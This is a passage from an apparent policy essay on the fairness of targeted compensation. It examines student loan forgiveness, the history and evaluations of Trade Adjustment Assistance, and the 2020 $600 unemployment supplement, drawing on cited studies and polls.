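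The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed the plan and went to court to stop it. In its poll, it asked people to assume that each cost would occur but not to assume any benefits, and economists disagree about how large some of those costs would be. It also ran the poll just before Biden's announcement and described a cap of $150,000, not the plan's $125,000. The answers still show that support was conditional, but not how many people believed the conditions would be met.

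The AP-NORC poll came from a news agency and a research organisation with no obvious stake in the outcome. The University of Chicago's public policy school helped run it, and one of the school's professors described existing forgiveness programmes in the announcement as an important source of relief for the most vulnerable borrowers (UChicago Harris, 2024). Unlike Cato's questions, the poll's wording leaned towards forgiveness, because it described borrowers' troubles and named no costs. Support was highest for forgiving the loans of people whose colleges had defrauded them (54 percent in favour, 18 percent opposed), followed by people who had paid on time for 20 years (49 percent to 23 percent). Views differed more by party than by personal experience with debt. Relief was important to 58 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans.

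### What relief and promises did to borrowers

Dinerstein and colleagues estimated that, without forgiveness, the people who received part of the $132 billion would have earned $115 a month more than borrowers who received none, and $193 more than the general population. After the cancellation, they took on about 9 cents of new debt, such as mortgages and car loans, for every dollar forgiven. Their earnings and employment fell, and the drop grew each month. Critics can describe this as paying people to work less, but some people may have left jobs they had kept only to pay off their loans. The figures do not distinguish between the two.

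Loan forgiveness seems to have brought Biden and the Democrats little political reward, although the evidence is indirect. Michigan Public suggested that young voters' enthusiasm for the 2022 plan may have helped Democrats in that year's midterm elections, but nobody had yet received any money from it. By April 2024, ABC News was asking in *Biden has forgiven billions in student loans. Voters may not have noticed* (2024) whether the president would get any credit. A month later, 30 percent of adults approved of how he was handling student debt. That figure covers the whole public, so it does not show whether borrowers whose loans he had cancelled changed their votes.

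Many more borrowers were promised relief and never received it. In *Beliefs and Actions under Government Policy Uncertainty*, Koustas, Weber and Yannelis (2026) surveyed borrowers on what they expected to happen and linked their answers to credit records. They also gave some people information that could change their expectations, which helps separate the effect of optimism from other differences between optimists and pessimists.

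Eligible borrowers who were more optimistic about forgiveness paid $40 a month less towards their loans and spent $100 a month more on everyday goods and services. This fits the worry that people will delay repaying if they expect relief. There was also some evidence that optimists put off large purchases until they knew whether their loans would be forgiven.

Some borrowers made a related mistake and expected the payment pause to continue. The government had repeatedly extended it, often calling the extension final. AEI, the think tank where Delisle worked, counts eight extensions before Congress barred any more in 2023. Borrowers who expected further pauses also paid $40 a month less and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be behind on their loans after payments resumed. Gioino (2026), in *Biden’s flip-flopping on student loan promises made borrowers increase discretionary spending*,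 attributes the 7.5-point increase to people who believed in relief generally, but the study's own summary links it to those who expected more pauses.

Some borrowers stopped paying for reasons beyond miscalculation. After the ruling, a 33-year-old contractor in Washington told Good Morning America that she had already paid about $33,000 and had sworn not to pay any more. Koustas and colleagues estimated that planning around the wrong expectation could harm borrowers by more than 43 percent of their original loan. For the study's median debt of $50,000, that is about $21,500, more than the plan would have cancelled for anyone.

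## Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Unlike Biden's plan, TAA required proof that the cause it named had harmed the people it helped, so for six decades officials had to decide which workers had lost their jobs because of imports. No other American programme has spent as long trying to compensate displaced workers based on why they lost their jobs.

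### The bargain of 1962

In January 1962, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for the power to halve tariffs, and to abolish some, in negotiations with other countries. In his message, which opens the House Committee on Ways and Means' *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (1962), he predicted cheaper goods and more jobs in exporting industries. He thought a sharp rise in imports might hurt less than half of one percent of workers. He argued that these people should not have to "bear the full brunt of the impact" of a policy that benefited the whole nation. He compared the government's duty to them with the help it had given people leaving military service.

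The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance came from David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, who proposed it to a presidential commission in 1954 and lost by 16 votes to 1, as Leibenluft recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). By 1962, unions had made their support for lower tariffs conditional on it. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, told the Senate that the aid was "indispensable to our support of the trade program as a whole".

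Kennedy promised that the program would not be a subsidy and would emphasize "adjustment" more than "assistance". The law offered free training, money to move to a new area, and a weekly allowance. Together with unemployment insurance, the allowance could replace 75 percent of a worker's earnings for a year, or longer for people in training. Unemployment insurance alone paid less in many states and usually stopped after 26 weeks.

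### How a worker qualified

Before workers could apply for assistance, a group of at least three of them, their union or their employer had to petition the government. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes what happened next under the rules of the 1980s.

An investigator at the Department of Labor checked that a significant number of people at the firm had lost their jobs or were about to, and that its sales or production had fallen. The investigator then asked whether imports of similar goods had "contributed importantly" to the decline, meaning at least as much as any other factor. The department wanted evidence that the firm's customers had switched to imports within the past two years. If the petition passed, the department certified the whole group. State offices then checked each person's eligibility and paid the allowances.

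The original test was much harder to meet. Under the 1962 law, imports had to be the major cause of the job losses, and the rise in imports had to result from a tariff cut that the United States had agreed to. If a factory had foreign rivals, ageing machines and a product that was going out of fashion, its workers could be fairly sure that imports had hurt them but have no way to prove that imports were the major cause, or that a particular tariff cut had increased them.

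### Sixty years of certifications

The number of people who qualified depended heavily on how Congress wrote the test and how strictly officials applied it.

| Period | Workers certified | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to late 1969 | 0 | The original test; officials approved none of the first 26 applications |
| Late 1969 to early 1975 | About 54,000 | Officials read the same law more generously |
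| 1975 to 1981 | 1.3 million | A 1974 law eased the test and raised benefits |
| 1982 | About 19,500 | Lower benefits and stricter decisions |
| 2010 | About 280,000 | Service workers could qualify, and the country was recovering from a deep recession |
| Since July 2022 | 0 | The programme is closed to new petitions |

Half of the workers in the third row qualified in 1980, when carmakers were laying off huge numbers of people. The programme cost $1.6 billion that year. The average worker in this period waited 14 to 16 months after a layoff for the first payment. Depending on the survey, between 50 and 71 percent of recipients were already back at work by then, and two thirds eventually returned to their old jobs. Payments meant to replace lost wages therefore often arrived as a lump sum when the worker was earning again, and looked much like a windfall. Only 4 percent of certified workers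 entered training. *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974 to New England* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that payments in New England were usually late and often inaccurate.

This record made the programme an easy target for cuts when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Congress reduced the allowance to the level of ordinary unemployment insurance and paid it only after that insurance had run out. It did not change the eligibility test, yet the share of successful petitions fell from 81 percent in 1980 to under 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. People who lost their jobs in 1982 had the same complaint as D, because colleagues with an equally good case had received help two years earlier. Applications also fell sharply, and one expert suspected that many workers thought the programme no longer existed.

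Congress rebuilt Trade Adjustment Assistance in stages. In the 1990s it extended eligibility to people whose factories had moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002 it added some workers who made components, and in 2009 it added service workers. In 2010, 280,000 people were certified as eligible, the most since 1980. A 2015 law extended the programme to June 2021, after which it ran for a year on narrower terms and was then phased out.

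Part of the programme remains. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* explains that workers certified before July 2022 keep a lifetime right to training. It gives the example of 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016, any of whom could still request training. States have to stay ready to serve these workers even in years when nobody applies. The department requested $28.8 million for the 2027 fiscal year, most of it to keep offices open to such requests, compared with the $790 million Congress provided in 2017.

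Twenty-nine U.S. House Democrats are sponsoring the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which would let workers file new petitions. The bill went to committee in March 2026 and was still there in September. Neither it nor a Senate bill from April 2025 has a Republican sponsor.

### Two workers with the same loss

Under TAA, a machinist whose firm lost its customers to a foreign rival could get a year or more of support and a free course. A machinist whose firm bought a machine to do the work got ordinary unemployment insurance, even if the two were the same age, had earned the same wage and lost their jobs in the same week. The CARIN criteria would not distinguish between two such workers if they also had equal need, equal work records and equally little control over losing their jobs.

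In the 1980s, workers who made shoes could qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but workers at another firm who made the rubber heels for those shoes could not. If a firm responded to foreign competition by automating and kept up its sales, the workers it laid off would not qualify, even though imports had led the firm to automate. The Office of Technology Assessment considered certifying entire industries to deal with such cases, but the government would then have had to define the boundaries of each industry.

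Some differences in who received help had nothing to do with imports. GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977) reported that most workers outside unions had never heard of the programme and that officials interpreted the law inconsistently. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1992) reported that a flawed certification process was still keeping help from many people entitled to it.

The case for treating the first machinist differently is that a government decision caused the loss, whereas nobody in government decided to buy the machine that replaced the second machinist. The government lowered tariffs because most people would gain, knowing that some would be hurt. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, where many towns relied on a single industry, told the Senate in 1962 that the government was for the first time accepting direct responsibility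 for injuries "traceable to national trade policy".

This argument fitted the programme fairly well in 1962, when the law required a link to a tariff cut. It fitted less well after 1974, when Congress dropped that requirement and imports could have risen for any reason. President Richard Nixon had already told Congress that most severe problems from import surges had nothing to do with lower trade barriers. Kennedy had also weakened the argument, perhaps without meaning to, when he tried to reassure Congress about costs. He said that most affected firms would face no more adjustment than they regularly did because of changes in taste or domestic competition. If so, it is hard to see why their workers deserved more than other people who lost their jobs.

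There is also some evidence that trade did more damage than other causes of job loss because it hit whole towns at once. But that is an argument from need, so it would justify extra help for any town that lost its main employer, including one where robots replaced the factory workers.

### Nixon's alternative and "burial insurance"

Nixon (1973), in *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Trade Reform Legislation*, argued that "all displaced workers are entitled to adequate assistance." He promised a separate bill setting minimum federal standards for unemployment benefits, "whatever the cause" of the job loss. Workers displaced by imports would get the higher benefits immediately, and everyone else would catch up once the new standards took effect. Only the extra help with training, job searches and moving would remain limited to workers displaced by imports.

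In 1974 Congress instead made the special programme more generous. Cost was one obstacle to equal treatment. In 1987, when TAA cost about $200 million a year, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that giving all displaced workers the same extended income support could cost as much as $2 billion. The Reagan administration was proposing to replace TAA with a single programme for all displaced workers that did not guarantee extended income support. This would have treated the two machinists more equally, but partly by taking that guarantee away from the first. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has since suggested extending TAA instead, to cover people who lose their jobs to technology or to major changes in government policy.

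The unions had a different objection. In 1973 Meany, who had called the aid indispensable 11 years earlier, dismissed it as "burial insurance". He had reason to feel cheated, since the country had lowered its tariffs in the 1960s and for most of that decade not one worker had received the promised help. But his phrase also implied that even prompt and generous aid would come only after the job was gone, and union members wanted to keep their jobs. An allowance equal to most of a wage makes up for much of the lost income, but someone who has worked at the same mill for 25 years also loses a skill, a position in the town and the company of colleagues.

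Free-market critics agreed that the bargain had failed. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Dorn complained that workers in heavily unionised industries had used the programme mainly as income during temporary layoffs, and that their unions had kept lobbying for protection anyway.

### Did the aid help those it reached?

Researchers began evaluating the programme in the 1970s, and most early results were poor. The best-known evaluation, by the research firm Mathematica for the Department of Labor, appeared in 2012. Leibenluft, a former budget official in the Biden administration, summarises it and the later studies.

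Mathematica compared TAA recipients with unemployed workers who had not taken part. Recipients fell behind at first because many were in training instead of working. After four years they had almost caught up in employment and earnings, and on some measures were slightly ahead. But their total income over the period was still lower, even with the programme's payments included. After adding the cost of government services, the researchers estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

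That figure leaves out any benefit from making freer trade politically possible, the programme's original purpose. It also depends on when the study stopped. Training takes time and money at the start and pays off later, if at all, so an evaluation that ends just as the trainees catch up will include nearly all of the costs and few of the gains. The trainees were also looking for work during the Great Recession. The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Someone who expects a good job next month has little reason to enrol in a two-year course, so the people who did enrol may have had worse prospects from the start.

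The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided this last problem in a 2018 study. The Department of Labor assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others from the same industry. If the assignment had nothing to do with workers' prospects, then which workers got a lenient investigator was close to random. Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 percent of petitions and strict ones 50 percent, and workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators later earn $10,000 more on average. Only a fifth of those workers owe their approval to the investigator's leniency, so approval must have raised their earnings by an average of $50,000.

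The numbers in that example are invented, except for the last. Using 20 years of census data, Hyman estimated that workers who retrained under the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 of income while training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short. Hyman calculated that the programme's benefits to society as a whole exceeded its costs.

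The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a programme can look bad after four years and good after ten. Hyman's comparison is the more convincing evidence of cause and effect, but it applies best to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator could change the outcome. It is weaker evidence about workers whose case was so strong that any investigator would have approved it. Hyman could measure the value of approval only because the programme was flawed and gave different answers to workers with similar claims.

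Ten years is too long for a 60-year-old to wait. Congress tried wage insurance for older workers, first as a pilot in 2002 and then on a larger scale from 2009, when it covered up to $10,000 of the gap between a worker's old and new pay. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above the minimum age of 50 with those just below it, who should have been similar in other respects. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years, after which the effect faded to zero. Eligibility also added $18,000 to earnings over four years. The researchers concluded that wage insurance returned more money to the government than it cost.

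That did not settle whether it was fair. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which opposed an earlier proposal to expand it, called the payments "handouts". A worker who was still 49 when eligibility was decided got nothing. Wage insurance also follows the rule of repayment very literally, so two people could stack the same shelves for the same hourly wage while the government topped up only one person's pay, because that person used to earn more.

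### Votes and petitions for tariffs

The programme's founders hoped it would also reduce opposition to trade. Three studies have tested this by comparing American counties or similar areas.

Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 presidential election, using TAA applications to measure where trade had destroyed jobs. Job losses from foreign competition cost the incumbent party more votes than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the government had refused a greater share of the workers who applied. Margalit also checked whether officials had rejected more petitions in counties that already leaned Democratic, but this did not explain the result.

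*The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, by Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc (2021), measured opposition to trade more directly by mapping requests for tariff protection over 25 years. After accounting for how badly trade had hit each county, they found fewer requests in counties with a history of successful TAA petitions. Rejected petitions had no such effect. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which often asks for tariffs, so it is not merely due to differences between industries. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You (2021) found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against existing trade deals, did slightly worse in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election in counties with higher approval rates for TAA petitions.

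The three studies all suggest that refusing aid is politically risky. Workers who apply and are turned down may feel worse than those who never heard of the programme, because applying gave them something to lose. Still, the studies compare places rather than people, so they do not show that the workers who received money changed their votes. A county with an active union might file better petitions and also vote Democratic for other reasons. Kim and Pelc found that Democratic candidates gained where petitions succeeded, which would fit either explanation.

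The effects were also too small to have changed the national debate over trade. By one estimate, competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early and mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

### Do people favour the victims of trade?

A special programme for trade makes more sense politically if voters think the first machinist has a better claim than the second. Trade does get more attention than automation. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) reports that by April 2020 Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets, and trade or tariffs in at least 528. The paper also cites an estimate by the economist Adam Posen that for every manufacturing job lost to Chinese competition, about 150 jobs disappeared through similar shocks in other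 industries.

Chaudoin and Mangini gave Americans a realistic news article about layoffs at a car plant and randomly varied the reason for them. In some versions, American or foreign technology had replaced the workers, and in others, American or foreign workers elsewhere had taken over their jobs. Respondents then said how much they supported helping the unemployed, for example through better benefits, and how much they supported stopping the cause through tariffs or limits on automation.

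Respondents leaned more towards helping the unemployed when American technology had caused the job losses, and put much more weight on tariffs when the jobs had gone abroad. They shifted back towards restrictions if the technology was foreign, and towards payments if the jobs had only moved to another American state. Whether the cause was foreign seems to have mattered as well as whether it involved machines. The researchers attribute this to many Americans wanting their country to be self-sufficient. Tariffs further that goal, while limits on American robots would hurt an industry in which the United States leads.

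The experiment measured the balance between two remedies, so it does not prove that people wanted to pay automation's victims more in absolute terms. But it does not support the idea that the public sees victims of trade as especially deserving of cash. An earlier experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people who read about jobs lost to trade wanted more protection and less compensation. The evidence on automation is mixed. In one American survey, reminding people about automation hardly changed their views on redistribution. A British study found that people who felt threatened by automation were at first no keener on redistribution than others, but arguments about the fairness of losing a job that way could change their minds.

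Stantcheva (2023), in *Understanding of Trade*, reached a more hopeful conclusion for programmes like TAA. In large American surveys, she showed some respondents a video explaining that trade can hurt certain groups and that the government could compensate them. Compared with respondents who had not seen the video, they were no more hostile to trade but more supportive of compensation. People who worried about those hurt by trade opposed free trade mainly if they thought nothing could be done to help them. The results may differ from Di Tella and Rodrik's because a vivid story about one factory makes people want to save the factory, while a general explanation that includes a possible remedy makes the remedy more attractive.

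If so, Kennedy's bargain could appeal to voters, but only if they believed the government would keep its side. By 1973, after 11 years of evidence to the contrary, the unions did not believe it would.

### Why the programme ended

There is little sign that resentment among people like the second machinist ended the programme. Resentment played some part in 1981, when critics could point to car workers who had collected payments after returning to work. But Congress cut the programme that year without closing it, and in 1987 special benefits for trade-affected workers still had strong support in both parties. The recurring complaints on record were that the programme cost too much, did too little, or helped people whom trade had not really harmed.

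The last complaint did lasting damage in a less obvious way, because the proof officials demanded to keep out the wrong people also kept out many of the right ones. Demos' *Broken Buffer* estimates that about 6.4 million jobs were displaced in import-competing manufacturing industries from 1979 to 1999. The Department of Labor's yearly figures, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA)*, add up to about 2.2 million certified workers over the same period, nearly a third of them in 1980 alone. Imports did not cause all of those job losses, so the gap overstates how many eligible workers were missed, but certification did not guarantee useful help either. The programme had so few satisfied users that few people would defend it, and the unions, its natural allies, cared more about preventing layoffs.

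Trade politics best explains when the program ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, Congress had usually renewed and expanded the aid together with laws that lowered tariffs. Aid for workers helped supporters of trade deals win votes. The main exception was the 2009 expansion, which Congress attached to an economic stimulus law during a recession. By 2021, the president's special authority to negotiate trade deals was expiring and neither party was pressing to renew it, so supporters of the aid had no trade bill they could offer to vote for in return.

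Opponents of Trade Adjustment Assistance did not need to win a vote to end it, because the 2015 law had set a closing date and the phaseout began automatically when Congress failed to act (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Two senior House Democrats blamed Republicans for refusing to engage, according to AJOT's *U.S. Worker Aid Becomes a Casualty as Biden Trade Authority Ends*. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) reports that the program had served more than 5 million workers since 1974, but it had only 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023, so few current participants could object to its closing.

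## The $600 unemployment supplement of 2020

In the late 1970s, workers who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance waited more than a year on average for their first payment. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of the American economy in March 2020, Congress wanted to pay people within weeks and did not ask why each worker had lost their job. The CARES Act added $600 a week to the benefit of everyone on unemployment insurance from April to July, regardless of their previous earnings. The act also covered self-employed and gig workers, who do not normally qualify.

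### Why Congress chose a flat sum

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance. Most states replace about half of a worker's former pay up to a weekly maximum, which in 2020 ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts. The average weekly benefit at the end of 2019 was $378. Congress chose $600 because adding it to the average benefit roughly matched the average worker's pay.

According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020), 47 Republican senators voted to cap each person's total benefit at their former pay, but states said they would need six to eight months to set this up. The flat $600 supplement was due to last only four months, so it would have ended before states could apply the cap.

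GBH (2020) reported that some state agencies used technology from the 1980s or earlier. The Department of Labor told Congress that states would find it "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" to pay individual top-ups, partly because they lacked information about claimants. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) presented the calculation itself as less of a problem, since states already work out an applicant's average weekly wage, but still called a percentage top-up "not practical or politically palatable".

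States struggled to deliver even the flat sum. In mid-April, Fortune's *States’ old systems struggle to pay out the extra $600 in unemployment* (2020) described a Connecticut warehouse worker whose state could not tell him when the money would come.

### Who got more than their old pay

The replacement rate is a benefit divided by the earnings it replaces. If a state pays half of a weekly wage *w*, the rate with the supplement is

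(0.5*w* + 600) / *w* = 0.5 + 600/*w*

The second term shrinks as the wage rises, so low-paid workers had the highest rates. The rate reaches 100 percent at a wage of $1,200, and people who earned less than that received more from benefits than from their jobs. A low state maximum lowers this break-even wage. If the state pays at most $500, nobody can receive more than $1,100, so the break-even wage falls to $1,100. The table uses this $500 maximum and includes the $300 supplement that Congress introduced later.

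| Former weekly pay | State benefit alone | With $600 | With $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 (50%) | $800 (200%) | $500 (125%) |
| $600 | $300 (50%) | $900 (150%) | $600 (100%) |
| $1,000 | $500 (50%) | $1,100 (110%) | $800 (80%) |
| $1,600 | $500 (31%) | $1,100 (69%) | $800 (50%) |

The $600 column satisfies the rule of equal shares, because everyone receives the same amount, but not the rule of repayment. The worker who earned $400 a week comes out $400 a week ahead, while the one who earned $1,600 is still $500 short.

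*US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Ganong, Noel and Vavra, 2020) applied each state's benefit rules to data on earnings. In the first version, from May 2020, the median replacement rate was 134 percent, and two thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had lost in pay. The Senate Republican Policy Committee put the average unemployed person's gain at 29 percent of former pay in Maryland and 77 percent in New Mexico. These percentages do not account for the health insurance that some of these workers also lost.

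### Essential workers

In an interview published by Michigan Public, Ganong illustrated the unfairness with two janitors. One worked in a hospital, faced a higher risk of infection and probably got no raise. The other had worked in a school that closed, and received unemployment benefits 50 percent higher than their wages. Like the two machinists in the trade programme, the janitors did the same job and had no control over which of them would receive the money, but here the one who had stopped working was better off.

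Many people in the hospital janitor's position noticed the disparity. American Compass interviewed a Cincinnati warehouse worker who privately resented the supplement. She earned $13.36 an hour, or $534 for a 40-hour week, which was less than the supplement alone. A Wisconsin grocery cashier, Katharine Thomas, received temporary hazard pay of $2 an hour, or $80 for a full week. "I felt very angry," she said in Michigan Public's *As 'Hero' Pay Ends, Essential Workers Wonder What They Are Worth* (2020). Fewer than a third of people who had to leave home to work got any extra pay. They also could not simply switch to unemployment benefits, because people who refuse work generally cannot collect them.

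Several of these workers wanted higher pay for themselves without wanting anyone else to get less. In Michigan Public's *When Essential Workers Earn Less Than The Jobless* (2020), Sandra Ellington, an airport cleaner in Ohio, said that she was not angry at people on benefits, who had families to feed, but that she "should be paid essential pay". These are a few interviews, some with members of campaigns for higher pay, so they do not show how common each attitude was.

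The need to pay people quickly is a good explanation for the flat $600, but it does not explain why essential workers got no supplement. EconoFact's *The Unemployed and Essential Low-Wage Workers After the CARES Act* (2020) proposed a 30 percent wage subsidy for 1.2 million cashiers, nursing home aides, cleaners and similar workers, at a cost of about $1 billion a month. In May, the House of Representatives voted for $200 billion in hazard pay, but Congress had not enacted it by the start of July.

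Another reply was that the government wanted people to stay at home. Unemployment insurance normally replaces only part of a wage so that recipients have a reason to look for work. In April 2020, a waiter who looked for work in person might have spread the virus. Staying at home was a contribution of sorts, which counters the complaint that recipients gave nothing in return. This reply became weaker once states began to reopen.

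Supporters could also point out that the flat sum helped people with the lowest wages most. I think this is the best need-based argument for the supplement, but the hospital janitor was also poorly paid and didn't receive the supplement because he or she was still working.

### The debate over extending it

Most Americans wanted the supplement to continue. In a Washington Post/ABC News poll reported by Common Dreams (2020), 58 percent favoured extending it beyond July. In a mid-July Fortune-SurveyMonkey poll, 68 percent did, including 86 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans (Lambert, 2020, *$100 per week?*).

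Support looked weaker when pollsters asked about a smaller payment. In a YouGov poll of 7,614 adults in late July, 40 percent favoured reducing the benefits and 46 percent opposed it (Ballard, 2020). In another YouGov survey that week, most people laid off because of the pandemic wanted the benefits to continue, but one in three would have set them below $600 (YouGov, 2020).

Republicans were much keener on another round of stimulus cheques, which 67 percent of them supported in the Fortune-SurveyMonkey poll. These cheques go to people with and without jobs, so they do not leave a worker worse off than an unemployed neighbour.

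Republican leaders mostly argued that the supplement discouraged work. Senator Ted Cruz complained that the government was paying people "a lot more money to stay home and not work". According to Boullt, Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia also criticised giving recipients a flat increase regardless of their income. House Democrats had already voted to extend the $600 to January 2021.

Senate Republicans proposed the HEALS Act, which would have paid $200 a week in August and September and then replaced 70 percent of lost wages. Under the 70 percent rule, the worker in the example above who had earned $600 a week would have seen weekly benefits fall from $900 to $420. The worker who had earned $1,600 would have received $1,120 before any cap, slightly more than with the $600 supplement. Almost all the cuts made to match benefits more closely to lost wages would therefore have fallen on low-paid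 workers.

### Speed against accuracy

State agencies said most of them would need 8 to 20 weeks to switch to a wage-based formula, so a switch begun in late July would have finished between late September and mid-December. Weighing speed against accuracy means comparing the harm of overpayment with the harm of underpayment. A worker who had earned $600 a week received $300 too much with the supplement and $300 too little without it. The errors are equal in dollars, but underpayment could cause someone to lose their home.

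Congress could also have chosen a smaller flat sum, such as $300, which states could have paid just as quickly. In the example, only people who had earned less than $600 a week would then have gained by losing their jobs. Higher earners would have lost more, and the worker on $1,600 would have received only half of former pay. Alternatively, Congress could have paid everyone $600 immediately and recovered the excess through income tax, but many low-paid people would have received bills for money they had already spent.

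The parties did not agree, and in most states the last $600 payments covered the week ending 25 July. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated in *BPC Analysis Finds Massive Drop in Wage Replacement Rates as Expanded Unemployment* that a median earner's replacement rate fell by nearly 90 percentage points.

On 8 August President Donald Trump used disaster funds to offer temporary payments of $300 a week. Only people entitled to at least $100 a week in ordinary benefits could receive them (Congressional Research Service, 2021). In a state that replaced half of wages, this excluded anyone who had earned less than $200 a week. Congress did not bring back a supplement until the end of December, when it set the amount at $300.

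### Did the supplement keep people from working?

In August 2020, Gallup asked people on unemployment benefits whether they would return to their old job if the government offered a randomly chosen supplement of $150, $300 or $450. The share who said "very likely" was 54 percent at $150, 48 percent at $300 and 52 percent at $450. People may say they want to work and then behave differently, so records of what they did are better evidence.

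*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) used Chase customers' bank records to check whether more people found jobs just after the $600 supplement ended and fewer just after the $300 supplement began. It also compared workers whose benefits changed by different proportions. If generous benefits kept people from taking jobs, low-paid workers should have been the slowest to find them, because their benefits rose most relative to their wages.

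Both methods showed a small effect. A 10 percent increase in benefits lengthened unemployment by roughly 1 percent under the $600 supplement, and by 1 to 2 percent under the $300 one. The researchers estimated that the supplements accounted for 5 percent of the national shortfall in employment but more than 20 percent of the recovery in spending. Households normally cut their spending after losing a job, but while the $600 supplement lasted, they spent more than before.

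The study does not show that benefits above former pay are always harmless. The researchers attributed about half of the effect's weakness to the supplements being temporary and new jobs being scarce, conditions that could recur in another recession. They attributed the rest to features of the pandemic, such as employers calling back workers they had laid off.

### The states that left early

The $300 supplement was due to run until 6 September 2021, but 26 states announced they would end it early. The National Employment Law Project's *States Cutting CARES Act Unemployment Benefit Programs Early* (2021) lists end dates from 12 June (Alaska, Iowa, Mississippi and Missouri) to 31 July (Louisiana). Courts ordered Indiana and Maryland to keep paying, so the supplement ended early in 24 states.

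Alaska, Arizona, Florida and Ohio ended only the $300 weekly supplement. The other 22 states that cut benefits early also ended the pandemic programmes for self-employed people and those who had used up their ordinary benefits. In an August 2021 draft of *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, Coombs, Dube and colleagues estimated that over 2 million workers lost all their benefits and another million or more lost $300 a week.

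Coombs and colleagues followed 16,253 recipients through their bank records. By early September, the share on benefits had fallen 36.3 percentage points more in states that withdrew than in states that did not, but employment had risen only 6.8 points more. That is about one extra job for every five additional people who left the benefit rolls.

Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021), in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the governors. Using a national household survey, they found that the flow of unemployed people into work rose by about two thirds after states ended the benefits early. They estimated that if every state had ended them early, the national unemployment rate in July and August would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower. But the share of households with no difficulty meeting their expenses fell by 5 percent, and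 they called the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

Both results can be true, because the number of people finding jobs can rise by a large percentage while most of the unemployed remain without work. Neither study isolates the effect of overpayment, because many of the people affected lost their entire benefit.

### Overpayment or the end of the emergency?

The emergency was clearly not over in July 2020, when about 30 million people were collecting benefits and 45 percent of Americans told YouGov that COVID-19 cases were rising in their area. Overpayment better explains why the supplement lapsed that month, because Republican leaders constantly objected to it and designed their replacement to remove it. It also helped them that the $600 would end without a vote, as Trade Adjustment Assistance later did. If the law had tied the supplement to the unemployment rate, its critics would have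 needed to pass a bill to stop it.

Overpayment explains less about why states cut benefits in 2021. The $300 supplement took far fewer people above their former pay, and 22 states also ended benefits for people who were self-employed or had been out of work for a long time. Some governors said that the emergency was ending. Maryland's Larry Hogan cited the recovery and the vaccination of 70 percent of adults (Lambert and Rapp, 2021, *The 25 states that are dropping the $300 weekly unemployment benefit*). Florida's announcement emphasised businesses that were ready to hire.

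But the states that withdrew were at very different stages of recovery. Early in 2021 unemployment was about 3 percent in Utah and 6.9 percent in Texas, and both ended the supplement on 26 June. The governor's party was a much better predictor of withdrawal, since 25 of the 26 states that withdrew had Republican governors.

There is also little sign that the public had stopped sympathising with people on pandemic aid. *Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Crabtree and Wehde, 2022) surveyed 1,650 Americans between late April and early June 2021, just as governors were announcing the cuts. On a six-point scale, agreement that recipients were not to blame for their finances averaged 4.43 for pandemic programmes and 3.99 for traditional welfare. This criterion, control, predicted support for continuing the aid better than the other three CARIN criteria in the study. But the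 questions covered pandemic aid in general, including stimulus cheques, so respondents may have been less sympathetic to the unemployed in particular.

Louisiana, the only state on the list not led by Republicans, ended its pandemic programmes as part of a compromise. Unemployed people there lost about five weeks of the supplement, worth $1,500 per person, and the legislature raised the maximum ordinary benefit by $28 a week from January 2022.

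## Cash given to some households in a village

The interviews with essential workers show that some people mind when others receive money and they do not. Economists have measured this reaction more systematically in poor rural areas, mostly in Africa, where charities and governments have given large sums to some households and nothing to their neighbours. They call a payment's effect on people who did not receive it a spillover. A spillover can be good, as when a shopkeeper sells more, or bad, as when prices rise or neighbours become envious.

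Several of the best-known trials took place in western Kenya with money from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends poor households cash by mobile phone to spend however they like.

### How a trial separates recipients from neighbours

Comparing people who got a payment with neighbours who did not can give a misleading estimate of its effect, because the payment may have changed the neighbours' lives too. If it made the neighbours poorer, the gap between the two groups would be larger than the recipients' gain.

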